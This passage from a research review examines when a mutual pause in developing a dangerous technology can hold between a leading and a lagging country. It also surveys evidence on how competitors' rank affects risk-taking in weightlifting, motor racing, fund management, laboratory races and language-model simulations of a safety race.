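A laggard with more computing power relies less on diffusion, so its progress slows less when the leader halts. If it had the same computing power as the leader but was still six months behind when the pause began, it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the 6.9 months needed, so the agreement could not begin unless monitoring were cheaper.

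When countries have equal capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a cheat needs as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months of full-speed development to gain a decisive lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it needs only six months' worth, the agreement never holds. Roussel and colleagues' model ranks equal countries the opposite way, partly because it includes neither secret breaches nor time to respond to them.

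### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The calculation also assumes that the leader has a fixed 12-month head start before its own cheating succeeds. If that period shrinks too as computing power grows, the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Gan's analysis also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the laggard cheated would still finish first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken would then be a defeat only if a lead of a few months were valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival.

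The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk in Gan's simulated race is 80%. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring could deter the laggard. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk is low enough that the leader would race, and the threat works. The agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

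How much a pause reduces risk depends on what happens after one country finishes. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but the risk is 79% if the other country also finishes.

### Two effects of a wider lead

A wider lead gives the leader more time to respond to a breach. But Gan points out that it might also raise the leader's chance of winning if the agreement collapsed into a race, which could make the agreement harder to sustain. A laggard that expects a smaller share of control gains less from an agreement that preserves the existing balance, while a successful breach is worth just as much to it. Deterring the laggard therefore takes more monitoring, yet it is willing to pay for less.

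If the leader would get 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the time needed to respond rises from 6.9 to 8.9 months, and the agreement ends in month 10.8 instead of 18.9. At 60%, the time needed is 11.2 months and the agreement ends in month 2.9. The lead is six months in every case because the model does not connect the size of the lead to the share of control.

We can roughly estimate the effect such a connection could have by combining the catch-up formula and the diffusion example above with an invented pairing of leads and shares.

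| Lead, in months of the leader's progress | Months for the laggard to catch up | Leader's share of control | Months needed to respond | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.74 | 50% | 6.89 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 55% | 8.94 | 3.13 |
| 8 | 13.84 | 60% | 11.15 | 2.69 |

The middle lead leaves the most time to spare. A wider lead would help throughout if the connection were weaker, and would hurt from the start if it were stronger. Catch-up time also rises more slowly than the lead, because a wider lead speeds up diffusion.

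Gan's argument and Stafford and Trager's model both allow for a lead that is too wide for an agreement, but they differ on which side leaves. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops sharing knowledge because it no longer fears the laggard, whereas in Gan's argument, the laggard becomes harder to satisfy because the agreement locks in a balance that favours its rival. Sharing more knowledge might keep Gan's laggard in the agreement, but Stafford and Trager's leader would need a stronger reason to fear a race.

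## Evidence from contests where risk can be measured

Depending on the model, the competitors who take the most risk are near-equals, a laggard within reach of the leader, or a leader with a lot to lose. To test these predictions, researchers need contests where they can see competitors' positions and how much risk each one takes. Weightlifting, motor racing, fund management and laboratory games all offer this to some degree. However, a competitor who fails in these contests mostly hurts itself. None of them includes a disaster that would wipe out everybody's prize, so they cannot show how fear of such a disaster would change behaviour.

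### Risk and rank in weightlifting

In most contests, researchers can infer risk-taking only from the results, which also depend on skill and luck. Weightlifters have to announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can directly observe how much risk they take. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the final score is the sum of their best lift of each type. After every round, the athletes can work out who is ahead. To separate the effect of rank from that of ability, Genakos and Pagliero compared the weights each athlete announced at different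 points in the same competition.

| Rank before the attempt | Extra weight announced, compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk-taking rises from first to sixth place and then falls. Below 17th place, it is no different from the leader's. A method that allows for the effect of earlier lifts on rank puts the sixth-placed athlete's extra weight at 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase between attempts. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the extra weight raises the risk of failure by only about two percentage points.

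The pattern resembles the behaviour of the runners in Stafford and colleagues' account, who cheat when somewhat behind and give up when far behind. But some of the pattern comes from how the sport awards prizes. The biggest differences between neighbouring ranks are between first and second and between third and fourth. Unlike an athlete in third place, one in fourth has no medal to lose.

Rank is also an imperfect measure of the gap, because second place can be one kilogram behind the leader or ten. Genakos and Pagliero therefore also compared athletes by their distance from rivals. Athletes who were close to the rival above them and far from the rival below announced 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides, and those far from the rival above and close to the rival below announced 1.2 kg less. These comparisons use only about 9% of the observations, since most athletes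 had close rivals on both sides. Athletes also took more risk in crowded contests, where more than half of their competitors were within 10 kg of them, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would suggest. Risk-taking still peaked at sixth place.

The leaders were more cautious, but they did not fail less often. For a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason. Together, the two estimates imply that an athlete in sixth place takes a bigger risk than the leader but fails less often, by roughly 8 percentage points. A researcher who saw only the failures would conclude that the leaders took the most risk.

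### Crashes and pressure from behind

Studies of motor racing measure risk by counting crashes. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, estimated the probability that a driver would crash in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, from 1990 to 2003. They measured how many competitors were close enough in the rankings to overtake a driver, and how many the driver was close enough to overtake.

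Bothner and colleagues found that drivers crashed more often when rivals just below them in the rankings threatened to take their place. This pressure from below had a larger effect than the chance to overtake a rival above. The effect was strongest when the rankings changed little from race to race, perhaps because drivers then paid more attention to their nearest rivals.

The result fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes fewer precautions when a laggard is close behind. It fits less well with models in which the racer behind takes the risks. However, the weightlifting results suggest that a driver under threat might crash more because of nerves rather than a decision to take risks. The study also compares drivers throughout the rankings, so it does not isolate the behaviour of the driver in first place.

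Formula One provides similar evidence about close rivals. In a summary of a 2018 study by Piezunka, Lee and colleagues, Greve reports that drivers of similar age collide especially often if they also have similar status. The same is true when the drivers are high in the rankings and the season is nearly over. This pattern fits the patent-race models, in which near-equals compete hardest close to the finish. But a collision involves two drivers and may result from rivalry or retaliation as well as haste.

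The evidence from team sports is less consistent. Genakos and Pagliero cite a study by Grund and Gürtler (2005), which found that losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* looked for the same tendency among professional teams in a two-stage tournament where one side started with an advantage. The data supported none of the predictions it tested: that the leader would try harder, that the leader would sabotage its rival, or that the team behind would take more risk in the final stage.

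### Fund managers who are ahead at mid-year

Investors put most of their new money into the funds that did best in the previous year. A manager who finishes near the top therefore gains much more than a manager in the middle would lose by dropping a few places. This gives managers who are behind at mid-year a reason to gamble.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this idea on 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. They measured risk by volatility, which is how widely a fund's returns swing. Funds losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility later in the year by more than winning funds did.

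Later studies disagreed, and Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, attributes the disagreement to a flaw in the method. Sorting funds by their first-half returns also sorts them by risk. Suppose two funds usually have a volatility of 15%, but in the first half of a good year one happens to have 18% and the other 12%. The riskier fund is likely to be ahead by June. If both then return to 15%, the loser will seem to have raised its risk and the winner to have cut it, although neither manager has reacted to the ranking. In a bad year, the riskier fund is likely to be behind, and the bias is reversed. After correcting for this, Schwarz still finds that losing managers increase their risk.

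Chen and colleagues tested their model, in which the leader plays safe only if its lead is large enough, on American funds from 1999 to 2022. They used daily returns and 58,419 annual observations of funds, comparing each fund only with others of the same style. Compared with funds in the middle, the top fifth at the end of June cut their volatility by 0.42 percentage points more, and the bottom fifth by 0.34 points more. The model cannot explain the cut by the bottom fifth, and Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who are doing badly may take less risk because they are afraid of losing their jobs.

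The size of the lead made a clearer difference. The next table compares the change in volatility of leading funds with that of mid-ranked funds, for rankings made at different times of the year.

| Position when ranked | Ranked at the start of July | Ranked at the start of September | Ranked at the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20%, but not top 10% | +0.10 points | +0.06 points | −0.11 points |
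| Top 10%, but not top 5% | +0.01 points | −0.42 points | −1.14 points |
| Top 5% | −1.90 points | −1.96 points | −2.27 points |

In July, only the funds furthest ahead noticeably reduced their risk. By December, funds with smaller leads were also reducing theirs, because their rivals had less time to catch up. This supports the simple result that a bigger lead makes a leader more careful. It also fits the example of long shots, in which a racer needs a larger lead to be safe when more time is left.

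The effect is modest for typical funds. Among the leaders in June, the median fund was 1.5 percentage points above the cutoff for the top fifth, and a fund at the 95th percentile was 3.4 points above it. Chen and colleagues estimate that this difference lowers volatility by about 1.1 points, compared with an average volatility of 20%. They acknowledge that other researchers have found leading funds taking more risk than trailing ones in some years.

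If a study finds that losing funds end up riskier than winning ones, the losers may have taken more risk or the winners may have taken less. Brown and colleagues favour the first explanation, and Chen and colleagues favour the second. The distinction matters for a dangerous technology, because total risk falls if the leader becomes more cautious and rises if the laggard takes more risk.

A leader that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model falls behind on average, but a fund manager who cuts risk does not. The fund contest also has a known end, on 31 December. The fund data therefore cannot test the claim that a leader takes more risk to protect the income from its lead.

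### Effort in laboratory races

Experimenters can choose the size of the gap, which removes much of the doubt about cause and effect. But patent-race experiments measure research spending rather than safety, so they test models of effort more directly than models of risk.

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with chance discoveries. Tied players invested more when they were closer to the finish, as the model predicts, although this may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. Most of the model's predictions about the gap between players failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps when the followers were far behind, and competition did not effectively end as the gap widened.

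Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to theory using a race with no luck. Two players chose no, low or high effort in each period, and each gained an extra point of knowledge if both did some research. In equilibrium, tied players both choose high effort. If one player is at least two points ahead, the leader chooses low effort and the other chooses no effort. Each participant played ten races with different starting positions, some closer to the finish than others.

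Tied players put in the most effort, leaders put in less, and followers put in the least. Players who started ahead won more often, and their behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of each session. But players still wasted some effort in races with an unequal start, where in theory they should have wasted none.

Luck is one possible reason for the difference between the two experiments. A follower in Zizzo's race could catch up by luck, while a follower in Kassab and Xie's could catch up only if the leader slowed down. This explanation would fit Fudenberg and colleagues' finding that a small head start is decisive when the follower cannot leapfrog the leader. However, the designs differ in other ways, including the extra knowledge that players gain when both invest.

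Kassab and Xie also summarise three earlier experiments that bear on the gap:

- Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition made firms that were level invest more and laggards invest less, which matches the discouragement effect.
- Silipo (2005) let players share their research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.
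- Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) ran perpetual races of the kind that Hörner studied. Participants responded less to changes in the set-up than a Markov perfect equilibrium predicts. A theory in which people usually pick the better option, but sometimes make mistakes, described them well.

Silipo's result supports Roussel and colleagues' finding that a mutual pause is easiest between equals, but suggests that the pause may not last until the end of a race. Breitmoser and colleagues' experiment gives reason to distrust exact cutoffs, such as the break-even lead in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If companies behaved like its participants, some would race at leads below the cutoff and some would pace at leads above it.

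### People choosing Safe or Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han added a choice about safety. They recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe after seeing their own and their rival's progress. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end.

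The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, so the results that follow are exploratory.

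The rival's previous choice had the clearest effect. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Position mattered too, but the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a lead of one step multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74. At that ratio, a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. The effect of position was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113).

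The effect of a larger lead also depended on how the player had been behaving. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates imply that a larger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The experiment offers some support for the idea that leaders are cautious and players who are behind are reckless, but leaders who had been choosing Unsafe did not clearly become more cautious.

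The rules of the game explain much of this behaviour, even if players have no special fear of falling behind. A player who loses never faces the setback, however often they chose Unsafe. Players who expect to lose can therefore take the extra 1.4 points per round without expecting a penalty, while a leader who chooses Unsafe risks the whole prize. In a race with a shared catastrophe, Unsafe choices would also endanger the loser, so players who were behind would have a reason to hold back that these participants lacked.

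The rules also made small leads very valuable. If a rival chooses Safe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same expects 59 points, counting half the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that player's chance of a setback is only 10%, so they expect about 99 points. This calculation, which follows from the payoffs but is not in the paper, helps explain why people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was high. The value of small leads also makes the game almost as decisive as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

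Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results do not establish cause and effect, because a player's position depends on what both players did earlier. Cautious players, for example, are more likely to fall behind bold ones. Giving some players a random head start, as Kassab and Xie did, would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of personality.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), among them Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play this game, including versions with three to five companies. They compared the models' sequences of choices with the published human data.

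Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could still react differently to being ahead or behind. In races with three to five players, the relation between rank and Unsafe choices varied with the model and the personality its instructions gave it. Adding players did not change behaviour steadily in one direction.

Before interpreting these choices, the team checked whether the models understood the game. Some could recite the rules but made mistakes tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. A model that miscounts progress may misidentify who is ahead, so its choices are weak evidence of how it responds to a lead. Supplying correct arithmetic changed some models' later choices, and so did relabeling the two actions without changing the rules.

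Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limit them to the models, instructions and settings they tested. Simulated races like these could cheaply test many gaps, which would be expensive with human participants. But if relabeling an action can change a model's choice, its response to a gap may depend as much on the wording as on the gap.
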